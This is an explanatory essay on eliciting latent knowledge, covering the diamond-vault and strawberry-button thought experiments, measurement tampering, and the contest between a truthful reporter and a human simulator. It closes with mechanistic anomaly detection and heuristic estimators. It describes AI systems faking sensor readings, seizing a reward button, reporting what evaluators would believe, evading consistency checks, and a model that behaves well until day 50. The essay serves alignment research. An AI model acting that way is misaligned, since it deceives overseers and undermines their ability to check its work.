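# Specifying a Concept to a Learned Model with Labelled Examples and Regularities

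## Background: a hidden fact, the sensors that report it and the people who label it

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. People often want such a model to report some fact about the world, or to make it true. They can teach it with sensor readings, such as camera images, and with labels, which are people's judgements about the examples ("safe", "stolen"). The model has to form a concept from these readings and labels. Its concept can agree with every reading and label in the training examples and still differ from the *target concept*, which is the fact that people had in mind.

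*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an example that later work keeps using. A building contains a diamond and many sensors and actuators, the devices that act on the room. An AI system runs the actuators because no person knows how to combine them to stop a skilled thief. The system's central component is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes a camera's recent images and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People then judge whether the forecast looks good.

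A person can follow some action sequences from start to finish. Others are far too complicated, so people have only the forecast to go on. The forecast may show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond will be there, or because the actions put a fake in its place or feed the camera a false picture. People cannot tell which, even though the question of whether the diamond is in the room has a clear answer. Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep to questions of this sort and leave borderline cases aside.

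### The causal chain and three ways to miss the target

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up on spotting outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), describes what causes the sensors to show that the diamond is safe. The diamond stays safe if nobody tries to steal it or if a clever defence stops the attempt. It then looks undisturbed on camera, and the pressure plate under it registers the usual weight. If people label the data, the causal chain continues with a person who looks at the readings, judges that the diamond is safe and records a label.

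An *upstream event* is something that helped cause the target fact, such as the absence of any thief. A *downstream event* is something that the target fact causes, such as the camera image, the person's judgement or the label. *Tampering* produces downstream events by some means other than the target fact. A robber who pockets the diamond, plays a recording to the camera and sets a stone of the right weight on the plate produces the same readings as a safe diamond would, and so the same judgement and label.

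A model can therefore go wrong in at least three ways. It can learn an upstream event, such as "nobody tried to steal the diamond". This concept works when there is no attempted theft, but when a defence stops a thief, it puts the safe diamond in the same class as a stolen one. It can learn a downstream event, such as "the camera shows a diamond", which is also true when someone puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. Or it can learn a category of causes that includes tampering, such as "the diamond is safe, or someone has faked the sensors". This last error can arise without any faked examples in the training data. As the Alignment Research Center points out, tampering may still have had a small probability there, and the best explanation of why the sensors show a diamond would then include tampering as one of the mechanisms.

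Four imagined nights at the vault separate these concepts. Each cell gives the verdict on whether the night counts as a success.

| Concept | Nobody comes | A new defence stops a thief | A thief takes the diamond and fakes both sensors | Nobody comes, but the camera breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: the diamond is safe | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Upstream: nobody tried to steal it | yes | no | no | yes |
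| Downstream: the camera shows a diamond | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Category with tampering: the diamond is safe, or someone faked the sensors | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A concept that is too broad accepts fakes, so the owner loses the diamond and no sensor reading shows it. One that is too narrow rejects good outcomes that the system reached in a new way. The Alignment Research Center treats this second error as a severe problem, since a detector of unusual causes might flag a creative defence as readily as a doctored camera. How much this matters depends on the use. If a rejection only prompts a person to check, a few needless ones do little harm. If the owner bought the system to invent defences, a concept that rejects every new defence defeats the purpose. Even then the loss is partial, because the system can still carry out plans that no person understands, so long as the picture of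 the diamond is produced in the familiar way.

### Latent variables, and a component that answers questions

In statistics, a *latent variable* is a quantity that nobody measures directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the term relative to an observer. A variable is observable for someone making a decision if they have immediate access to its value at that moment, and latent for them otherwise. The paper's historical example is Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it remained latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A variable can also be latent for two parties who have the same data, even if one of them can infer more from it. The paper describes a drone that streams its laser range readings to a human operator. Both receive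 the same cloud of points, but only the drone's software can work out the shape of an obstacle from it.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to raise a score, which developers can compute only from what they observe. The safety of the diamond in the vault is latent for them, so it can affect the score only through the camera and the people watching.

The predictor may still hold the missing information. Suppose a robber is going to steal the diamond and doctor the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show the diamond in place. To make that forecast, the predictor must somehow account for the doctoring in its calculation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough for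 people to reject the plan, even if they did not understand how the tampering worked.

Building a truthful reporter is hard for two reasons. First, it also learns from human labels, so it may learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. Second, the predictor may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a diamond. It might record what occupies each point in space, and the reporter would then have to search those points and translate the result into "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described this translation between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

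### Examples that people trust and examples that they cannot check

Programmers face a version of the vault problem in everyday work. They check code with unit tests, short automatic checks that a function returns the right output for particular inputs. A model trained to pass the tests can either write a correct function or alter the tests so that they pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce a division of the data that most experiments on the subject need in some form.

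Each example in their scheme has several measurements, m₁ to mₖ, each positive or negative, and a true answer y. In the *trusted set*, every measurement equals y. These examples are simple enough for people to be confident that the labels are right and that nothing has interfered with the readings. The *untrusted set* is wider and harder. There, if y is positive, all the measurements are almost always positive too, but sometimes every measurement is positive and y is negative. Roger and colleagues call such a case a *fake positive*, and a case in which the measurements and y are all positive a *real positive*. People do not know which cases are which, and they cannot find out by checking a sample, because the untrusted set consists of the examples they do not understand.

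A trusted set can come from an early stage of training. While a model imitates human demonstrations, people can follow what it does and rule out tampering. Later, when it learns by trial and error to raise its score, its behaviour may become too hard to follow. Christiano and colleagues imagine getting their trusted set from a weak AI that operates the vault in ways people can understand. This AI may even try to tamper with the camera, as long as the attempt is obvious to everyone watching.

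### Why planning makes fakes likely

A convincing fake seldom happens by accident. If a predictor only watches the vault, a fake needs a thief with some skill. Once a system uses the predictor to choose its own actions, the search itself can turn one up. Write ô(a) for the readings that the predictor forecasts after the action sequence a, and S for the score that people, or a model of their judgements, give to those readings. The planner chooses

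a* = the sequence a with the highest S(ô(a)).

This rule does not refer to the diamond itself. Suppose that the camera would show a diamond with probability 0.90 under the best honest defence and 0.99 under a looped recording. The planner will choose the recording if its search is wide enough to include it, even without any ill will towards the owner.

Roboticists already use this kind of planning. *WB-RSI* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that forecasts the camera frames each candidate movement would lead to, estimates from those frames how far the task would advance (for instance, how high a box would rise) and performs the movement with the best estimate. It then uses sensor readings to judge whether the movement worked. The full system, which also reuses remembered skills and looks around before it acts, succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts on average across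 five physical tasks. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, covers methods in which the user supplies a goal image and the planner adjusts its actions until the forecast frames come close to it. None of this is evidence of tampering. The humanoid picks from a small set of candidates built from known movements, so it has little room to find a way to fool its own camera.

*Environmental goals*, a page on the explanatory wiki Arbital, gives a toy problem about what happens when an AI's range of actions widens. The AI is supposed to put an apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button on seeing one there. The AI could also earn the reward by using a fake apricot, seizing the button, changing the signal that the button sends, or taking over the incoming signal. Let E₁ equal 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, and let R be the reward. During early training,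 the designers clip the AI's actions to a narrow range, such as 0 to 0.5. Within that range, certain other features of the environment stay at zero, and as long as they do, R = E₁. A wider range of actions can switch those features on, and some of their settings yield a reward without an apricot, more often than producing an apricot does. Arbital presents as an untested prediction that the AI will first learn to produce apricots, then switch to the easier way of getting the reward once its range widens.

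Installing more cameras that watch one another is an obvious remedy, which Christiano and colleagues think is sensible but decline to rely on. A sufficiently capable system might defeat all the cameras together, and they consider it dangerous and unstable for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Besides being harder to fool, extra sensors can reveal a *regularity*, a pattern in the data that needs an explanation. When a camera and a pressure plate agree far more often than chance would allow, a natural candidate explanation is a fact in the world that influences both. People can use such regularities, as well as labels, to point to the diamond.

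### Where the question came from

The problem is older than the vault. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, posed it for an AI that learns about strawberries through a webcam. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, wanted the AI to form a concept of what caused the image. An AI that had learned only an arrangement of pixels might carry out its task by holding a picture up to the webcam. He proposed a toy version of the problem, which he still rated as pretty difficult: exhibit an algorithm that

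- (a) has a causal model of its environment;
- (b) can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of raw sense data;
- (c) can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- (d) has the potential to spoof its own senses or to make fake versions of objects;
- (e) demonstrably learns a goal about the nearby cause of its sense data, in that it pursues only that goal even when it has the option of spoofing itself.

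Conditions (b) and (d) are needed because an algorithm that could not represent "these pixels" as a goal, or could not fake anything, would pass the test without having solved the problem. Arbital also requires that the designers leave no reading that matches the target whatever the AI does, since the AI may have learned to pursue that reading instead. Yudkowsky traced a longer chain behind the label, from the strawberry farm to the hand on the button, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016).

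Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, were interested in the problem long before Christiano and colleagues, according to the latter. The December 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues recast the problem for models that learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It also moved the emphasis from what an AI pursues to what it can truthfully report.

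### Four kinds of evidence

Much of the early work consists of thought experiments and informal proposals. These suit a search for methods that can never fail, because one coherent counterexample is enough to rule out such a method. Christiano and colleagues drop a proposal as soon as someone describes a case that defeats it. However, a counterexample doesn't show how often the case would arise. Theorems are certain given their assumptions, so the assumptions need as much scrutiny as the proofs. Friedl and colleagues, for example, assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the translation problem that ARC treated as central.

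In controlled experiments, researchers can count a method's errors because they arranged the tampering themselves and so know the truth. Roger and colleagues, for example, wrote the discrepancies between measurements and truth into their data by hand instead of waiting for an AI to produce its own. Observing trained models shows what systems do when nobody has scripted the tampering, but it is then harder to establish which concept a model learned and why.

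## Why labels from ordinary conditions fit several concepts equally well

### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky's argument about the pointing finger concerns an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. Two people teach it what they mean. One chooses objects, some of them strawberries, and sets them on the pedestal. The other watches and presses a button to mark an example as positive when she sees something that looks like a strawberry. After training, the AI itself will be able to put objects on the pedestal.

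The button press comes at the end of a causal chain. A farm grows a strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, takes it for a strawberry and moves her hand to press the button. In training these events happen together or not at all, so a learner could use any of them to separate positive from negative examples. "It came from a strawberry farm" refers to an earlier event in the chain, and "it looks like a strawberry to her" and "something pressed the button" refer to later ones, but all three sort the training examples exactly as the target concept does.

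The agreement ends once the AI has more options. A realistic plastic strawberry doesn't come from a farm, but it fools the watcher and she presses the button. A small robot that sprouts legs, runs across the room and presses the button itself also produces a positive label, without fooling anyone.

More examples of the ordinary kind don't help, for a reason that probability theory makes plain. For two candidate concepts C₁ and C₂,

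P(C₁ | labels) / P(C₂ | labels) = [P(C₁) / P(C₂)] × [P(labels | C₁) / P(labels | C₂)].

If both concepts predict every label with certainty, the last factor is 1 however many labels there are, so training leaves the odds between the two concepts unchanged. Only an example to which the concepts assign different labels can change those odds.

### Why mistakes favour the wrong concept

When people mislabel examples, the downstream concepts fit the labels better than the target does. Suppose the watcher slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither facts about strawberries or farms nor her opinion of the scarf explain this label. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, a learner would have to take into account that a banana peel on the floor makes a press more likely. Similarly, if a few fake strawberries among the training objects have fooled her,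 the most accurate prediction depends on what people mistake for strawberries.

Concepts near the end of the chain have this advantage over concepts near the start, which cannot account for accidents that happen later. The later concepts still account for what happens earlier, because real strawberries do cause presses.

An AI that ran experiments to find out which concept was meant would confirm the wrong one. To tell "she thinks it is a strawberry" from "something pressed the button", it could press the button while she is looking at an empty pedestal. The label would be positive, which supports "something pressed the button". Similarly, testing "it is a strawberry" against "it looks like one to her" with a plastic strawberry would support the second concept. Giving a third person an override button would only add a step between the strawberry and the label, since a capable AI could learn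 to predict and deceive that person as well.

### An illustration: three wrong labels in a thousand

A rough calculation shows how the number of labels matters. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that 3 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, and that the errors are systematic, so that anyone who knew the labeller's habits could have predicted them. One standard way to compare two explanations is to ask which gives the shorter message, when the message has to state the explanation and then reproduce every label exactly. The target concept does not predict the 3 errors, so its message must list them as noise. At an error rate ε, this costs on average

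H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits per label.

For ε = 0.003, this takes 0.0295 bits per label, or about 29 bits for all 1,000. As a check, there are about 166 million ways to choose 3 labels out of 1,000, so singling out one takes 27 bits.

A model of the labeller predicts the errors, so it needs no extra bits to encode them as noise, but it takes more bits to state because it has to describe a person as well as strawberries. Its total is shorter only if the extra description takes fewer than 29 bits. That is about four letters of plain text, which is hardly enough to describe anyone's habits. With a million labels and the same error rate, the allowance is about 29,000 bits, or roughly a page of text. More labels of the same kind therefore make the problem worse, because each one adds to the bits needed to treat errors as noise, while the description of the labeller stays the same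 length.

If that description took 10,000 extra bits, the target concept would lose its advantage at about 340,000 labels. For it to keep that advantage with a million labels, people would have to make fewer than about 860 errors instead of 3,000.

This can happen even if the errors are only partly predictable. If all 3 fell among 10 examples that the labeller saw in poor light, a model that took the light into account would need about 9 bits to encode them instead of 29. Purely random errors favour neither explanation. The calculation shows the direction of the effect, but not when a real network would switch, because training a neural network is not literally a search for the shortest message. Describing the labeller may also take fewer bits than it seems to, because, as Christiano and colleagues note, a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a good model of human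 behaviour, which a reporter could reuse.

Friedl and colleagues model a perfect learner as a "robustly capable" system, one that gives the highest-scoring answers under every change in its surroundings. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's readings, and its score depends on the actual weather. If it learns that the wind gauge has jammed, it stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other readings. They proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system will give the answers the evaluator believes, and so will be dishonest.

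Real models fall short of this ideal, but they still learn their teachers' errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong language models overfit to wrong labels from weaker supervisors because they fit data so well. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work in which students learn a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the arrangement of the data allows correction.

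Christiano and colleagues consider labelling mistakes the more manageable part of the problem. People could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that quirks of wording no longer count as errors. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and the labeller could then leave out the doubtful cases. Developers could also look for the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly, and check or discard them. How accurate the labels must be depends on how many the reporter needs. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will do, but a billion labels without a mistake would require a rate of about one in a billion. A training method that favoured the right reporter when the labels were perfect would also tolerate some errors, so Christiano and colleagues concentrate on whether any such method exists.

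### Two reporters with the same score

In the main test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows, with a rule giving the probability of each variable's values given the values of the variables that point to it. The two networks contain different variables, as with the predictor that records only what occupies each point in space.

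One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, uses the predictor's variables to compute the value of each human variable, such as where the diamond is. The other, the *human simulator*, takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

If people judge every training example correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training and earn the same score. They differ when a plan involves tampering that people could not detect. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. A planner that relies on the simulator's reports to choose actions would again have an incentive to fool the camera.

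The same thing can happen without cameras. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. All the labels are right, but the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. These predictions would differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

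Christiano and colleagues examine remedies through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a world where that training could still produce a bad reporter.

The builder first proposes collecting harder examples. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result from inside knowledge. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and gives the wrong answer, so a reporter that copies the observer is penalized in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred. This reporter correctly answers every training example that the translator does. It fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory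 through a property of transistors that no person knows about.

The next proposal is to give the labellers AI assistants, which could help them learn new science until they understand the transistors too. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and competent. They object that gradient descent may find a useful pattern with far less computation than anyone would need to find it and explain it in terms that people understand. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If so, within any realistic limit on computation, the vault's AI would still have learned patterns that the labellers don't understand, and a reporter that simulates a human as well informed as that limit allows would pass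 every test.

People could instead search directly for the change to their own model of the world that most improves its predictions. This closes the gap in knowledge, but the best predictive model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people using it could then label only the observations.

Because no dataset reliably separates the two reporters, the builder tries to choose between them by how they work internally. A penalty on complexity favors the translator only if its dictionary is simpler than the simulator's model of human reasoning, and the length of that dictionary depends on the predictor. Suppose the predictor models the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. People never see single cells, only the number of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand, and they know the larger patterns as objects that drift, flicker or stand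 still. The translator has to store the exact arrangement of cells that makes up each object, while the simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. These rules grow more slowly than the arrangements as the objects get larger, so for large enough objects the simulator is the simpler program and the penalty favors it.

A penalty on computing time has a similar problem. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason from the video to a human conclusion. But if the human reasoning needed in training is fairly easy, the time it takes stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the time needed to look through the predictor's variables increases, so the penalty can end up favoring the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a well-chosen dataset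 might force the simulator to make very hard inferences.

Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation to answer. Information that a robber has taken the diamond should be available before the final camera image, so the translator could answer sooner. The breaker describes a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether it will be. A reporter penalised for delay could answer "safe" at that point, based on what people will believe.

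The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the assumption that a simulator ignores most of that state. But a bad reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without carrying any information about the diamond.

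The last remedy compares answers across many inputs. Suppose that a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops the theft, and consider plans that repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. Such plans fake the camera image 49 per cent of the time and save the diamond 1 per cent of the time. People notice the memory accesses but do not realise that they matter, so they give each outcome a probability of 1 per cent. The camera shows a diamond in about half of the cases, and in those cases the simulator divides its answers evenly between a faked image and a saved diamond.

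| Reporter | Camera faked | Diamond safe | Both at once | Both at once, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

In the simulator's answers, a faked camera and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although nothing in the vault links them in this way. People could penalise reporters for such patterns. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could look for the same patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. It would have to identify where human expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. But a medium-sized model might be enough. If the human network has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹²N, a model of size 2N could find many of the human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues call their own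 argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may yet make honesty the strategy that needs the least computation.

Translation can get harder as the predictor grows, whereas the difficulty of simulating a person depends on how complicated human reasoning is. Several of these counterexamples depend on that difference, so they are more convincing for a very large, alien predictor than for a smaller one that already represents diamonds much as people do.

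### The labelling dilemma

The concepts agree in ordinary conditions, so people need correct labels for unusual cases to tell them apart, in which the target fact comes about in a new way or a fake looks perfect. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains why such labels may be hard to get. Some unusual cases, such as patterns that a special "glider gun" emits, may exist only in worlds with complex AI systems, and those systems could also tamper with the sensors in ways that fool the labellers.

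The same essay also describes an AI that wages a complicated military campaign to protect a convoy delivering the last surviving strawberry. People want the AI to count this as a success, although it looks nothing like a trip to the supermarket. However, an AI that can run such a campaign can also carry out an equally complicated plan that ends with a convincing fake on the plate. People watching from outside can't tell which of the two has happened, so they can't label either. They can confidently label only the examples on which the concepts agree.

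People can stage fakes, for example by putting a photograph in front of the camera or a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, and label them correctly because they set up the scene themselves. These examples rule out crude concepts such as "the camera shows a diamond". They don't rule out "what a careful and well-informed person would conclude", because that concept also gives the right answer for every fake people can stage.

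People could also check later by walking into the vault. Christiano and colleagues treat a visitor as another sensor. In the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. That would take far more ability than tampering with a camera, so spot checks can supply some of the missing labels when the system is less capable.

### Narrow concepts, questions in words and simplicity

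One reply is to keep the AI close to the cases people have labelled. The explanatory page *conservative concept* defines conservatism as drawing a boundary that is simple and includes as few things as possible. Suppose the positive examples are the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the negative examples are even numbers. "All odd numbers" fits, but so does "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which includes nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19", which includes seven. A list of the four examples is narrower, but it isn't a simple rule, and it excludes every new case.

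The page applies this to making a burrito that is safe to eat. If an AI learns the simplest rule that separates five burritos from five other objects, people may have to show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin, then one containing ricin, and so on for every poison. A narrow rule might exclude all poisoned burritos because none of the five good burritos was poisonous. The rule has to classify the objects that cause the images rather than the images themselves, since a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical.

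This last condition brings back the original problem, because the learner still has to settle on a cause. Narrowness helps with outright fakes, which have unusual causes, but it also rejects a clever new defence of the diamond. The page itself warns that a powerful search may find whatever dangerous cases remain inside the boundary. Christiano (2016) objected that the value of conservatism depends on what "burrito" means. If it means whatever a thorough test would eventually recognise as a burrito, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will already use it to earn its reward, and doesn't need to be told to be cautious. If people instead hope that the AI will apply the word as they intended in cases that no test covers, Christiano thought they had little chance of success.

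Another reply is to have the AI ask questions. *inductive ambiguity*, a page about noticing when examples fit more than one concept, uses an old fable about a network trained to find tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A person looking at the photographs might have asked which difference mattered, but the usual methods for choosing informative questions would not necessarily do so. If the system had already settled on brightness, it might show its users blank images of medium brightness and ask whether they contain tanks. The answer "no" would only move the boundary towards brighter images. The system needs to notice that a second concept also fits the examples.

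Yudkowsky suggested that the AI ask in words about a hypothetical strawberry, because a physical test always favours the concept "whatever makes the watcher press the button". The watcher would press the button for a plastic strawberry that fooled her, but if told it was plastic, she would say that it doesn't count. People can often judge a described case correctly when they would misjudge it on sight. This method depends on a description that faithfully translates the AI's picture of the situation into human terms. A direct translator could provide one, but a human simulator would describe the plastic strawberry as real. The AI also has to choose which ambiguities to raise. It might ask at length about trivial ones, such as whether the diamond may face north, before asking whether a photograph of the diamond will do.

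Training might favour the simpler concept without any special help, since a strawberry is simpler to describe than a person's psychology. Yudkowsky thought that, with the machine learning of the time, it might be possible to keep everything about the watcher in a separate part of the model and forbid the strawberry concept from using it. He worried that a more capable system would get around this rule, perhaps by describing the object on the pedestal with properties so intricate that they amounted to a model of how the watcher would react. The Alignment Research Center once hoped to pick out the target by taking the simplest explanation of the training data. It still considers this better than other penalties on the reporter, but doubts that it always works.

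*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to use what a model has already learned. A language model is trained under evaluators of varying quality and told which quality applies. At deployment, the user asks for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. The paper cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity carries information about truth even without labels for it. These findings make it more plausible that the model has relevant information to elicit. But no ideal evaluator labels any training examples, so the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it was trained under, and "what a still better-informed person would say" fits their labels as well as "what is true" does.

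### What decides between concepts when labels do not

A second theorem by Friedl and colleagues applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in labelling the training data but would make some under other conditions. If the training method does not favour any one of the systems that are robustly capable on the training conditions over the others, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee honesty unless the training method somehow favours the honest system.

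Actual training methods probably favour some of the concepts that fit the labels over others, because the design of the network, its earlier training and the small steps of gradient descent all make some solutions easier to reach. The theorem and the thought experiments do not show which concepts these influences favour, or how strongly. They establish that the labels alone do not determine which concept a model learns, so anyone who expects it to learn the target concept needs a reason besides its score on the labelled examples.

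Experiments in which weak models label examples for strong ones give mixed evidence about what training finds. The strong models often do better than the weak models, so they are not simply copying them. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that this advantage shrinks when conditions differ from those in training, and that in some cases the strong model does worse than the weak one.

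## Defining a concept as the usual cause of a regularity

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center proposed a way to specify a concept without labelling it. People start with situations in which the diamond looks safe on camera and they are confident that nobody has tampered with anything. They find out what inside the predictor causes it to forecast a safe-looking diamond in those situations. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, they check whether the cause is the same, and treat the plan as suspect if it isn't. This method doesn't require them to label convincing fakes.

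The method relies on a regularity in camera images that would almost never arise by chance. An image of a diamond is a specific arrangement of millions of pixels, cameras at different angles show consistent views of the diamond, and it looks the same from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor must account for this regularity.

There are two ways to explain why a model predicts that diamonds will last. One is that its developers trained it to match a world in which diamonds last. The other refers only to the inputs and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and traces how the model computes the prediction from them. ARC wants this second, mechanistic kind of explanation. It should be possible to give one, because once the weights are fixed, the training history no longer affects what the model does. The explanation will vary from model to model. A simple predictor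 might contain a list of objects that stay put until something moves them. A more detailed one might track atoms and light, and predict a steady picture because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but only because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made something that reflects light the same way. The original atoms did not stay where they were, so the usual explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that this explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally lasts because small disturbances cannot dislodge its atoms, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

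The check examines the predictor's computation, not the vault itself, so it can only reveal tampering that the predictor models. If the predictor doesn't model the robber's plan, it will forecast an undisturbed diamond through its usual computation, and the check won't detect the tampering.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means checking whether a model's output on a new input arises from the same internal causes as on the trusted set. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, compared it with ordinary anomaly detection in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. A factory that doesn't know what a bad widget looks like can measure its widgets and hold back any that are far from the average. This doesn't work if the bad widgets have normal measurements, just as a well-faked camera image looks normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for differences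 in how the model arrived at its output.

Let the function f assign a number to each input, such as a score for how safe the diamond looks in the model's forecast. On the trusted set, f varies around its average E[f]. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons as the variation on the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

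An input may look strange without causing an alarm. Xu's example is a model that has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than any in its training. If it adds them by the same procedure, nothing is wrong. He and Filan also discussed an AI whose training covers only the first 40 days. It checks the date, behaves well until day 50 and then turns on people. Any full explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails, so people could stop the AI without knowing what it was about to do.

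The difference can be harder to see with language models. A character in a story might answer a factual question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because the model has inferred that the character doesn't know it. The text could be the same in both cases.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

The Alignment Research Center works through the proposal in the Game of Life, whose rules are simple enough for rough calculations. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells. After four steps in empty space, it reappears one cell to the right and one cell down.

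Imagine scientists who know nothing about the rules or about gliders. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. This pattern actually occurs on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it is made of.

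They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose the trained model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the two sensors would have recorded. Its readings contain the same excess of A-then-B patterns. Some part of its computation must correspond to the travelling object, and the scientists want to find it.

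### Estimating without a proof

Running the model many times would only show how often the pattern occurs. A proof would show why, but nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. ARC proposes something in between, a *heuristic argument*, which is a non-rigorous derivation of how often a computation behaves in some way.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base heuristic arguments on the default rule that quantities are treated as independent until someone gives a reason not to. Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. This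 and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same rule also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, until someone points out that one of the two numbers is always even. Heuristic arguments therefore remain open to revision in a way that proofs do not.

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that would take in such arguments and return the best guess they support. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) illustrate how it should behave using the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no information about the digits, it should estimate an average of 4.5 for each, for a total of 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should change the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given a proof for every digit, it should return the true total, 78.

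Nobody has found an adequate estimator for computations in general. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good one should have and reports that no known estimator has all of them. The crudest method treats every step of a computation as independent of the others. The paper applies it to a small circuit whose output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is on. The method gives each gate a probability of 3/8 of being on, and so gives the output a probability of

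3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree.

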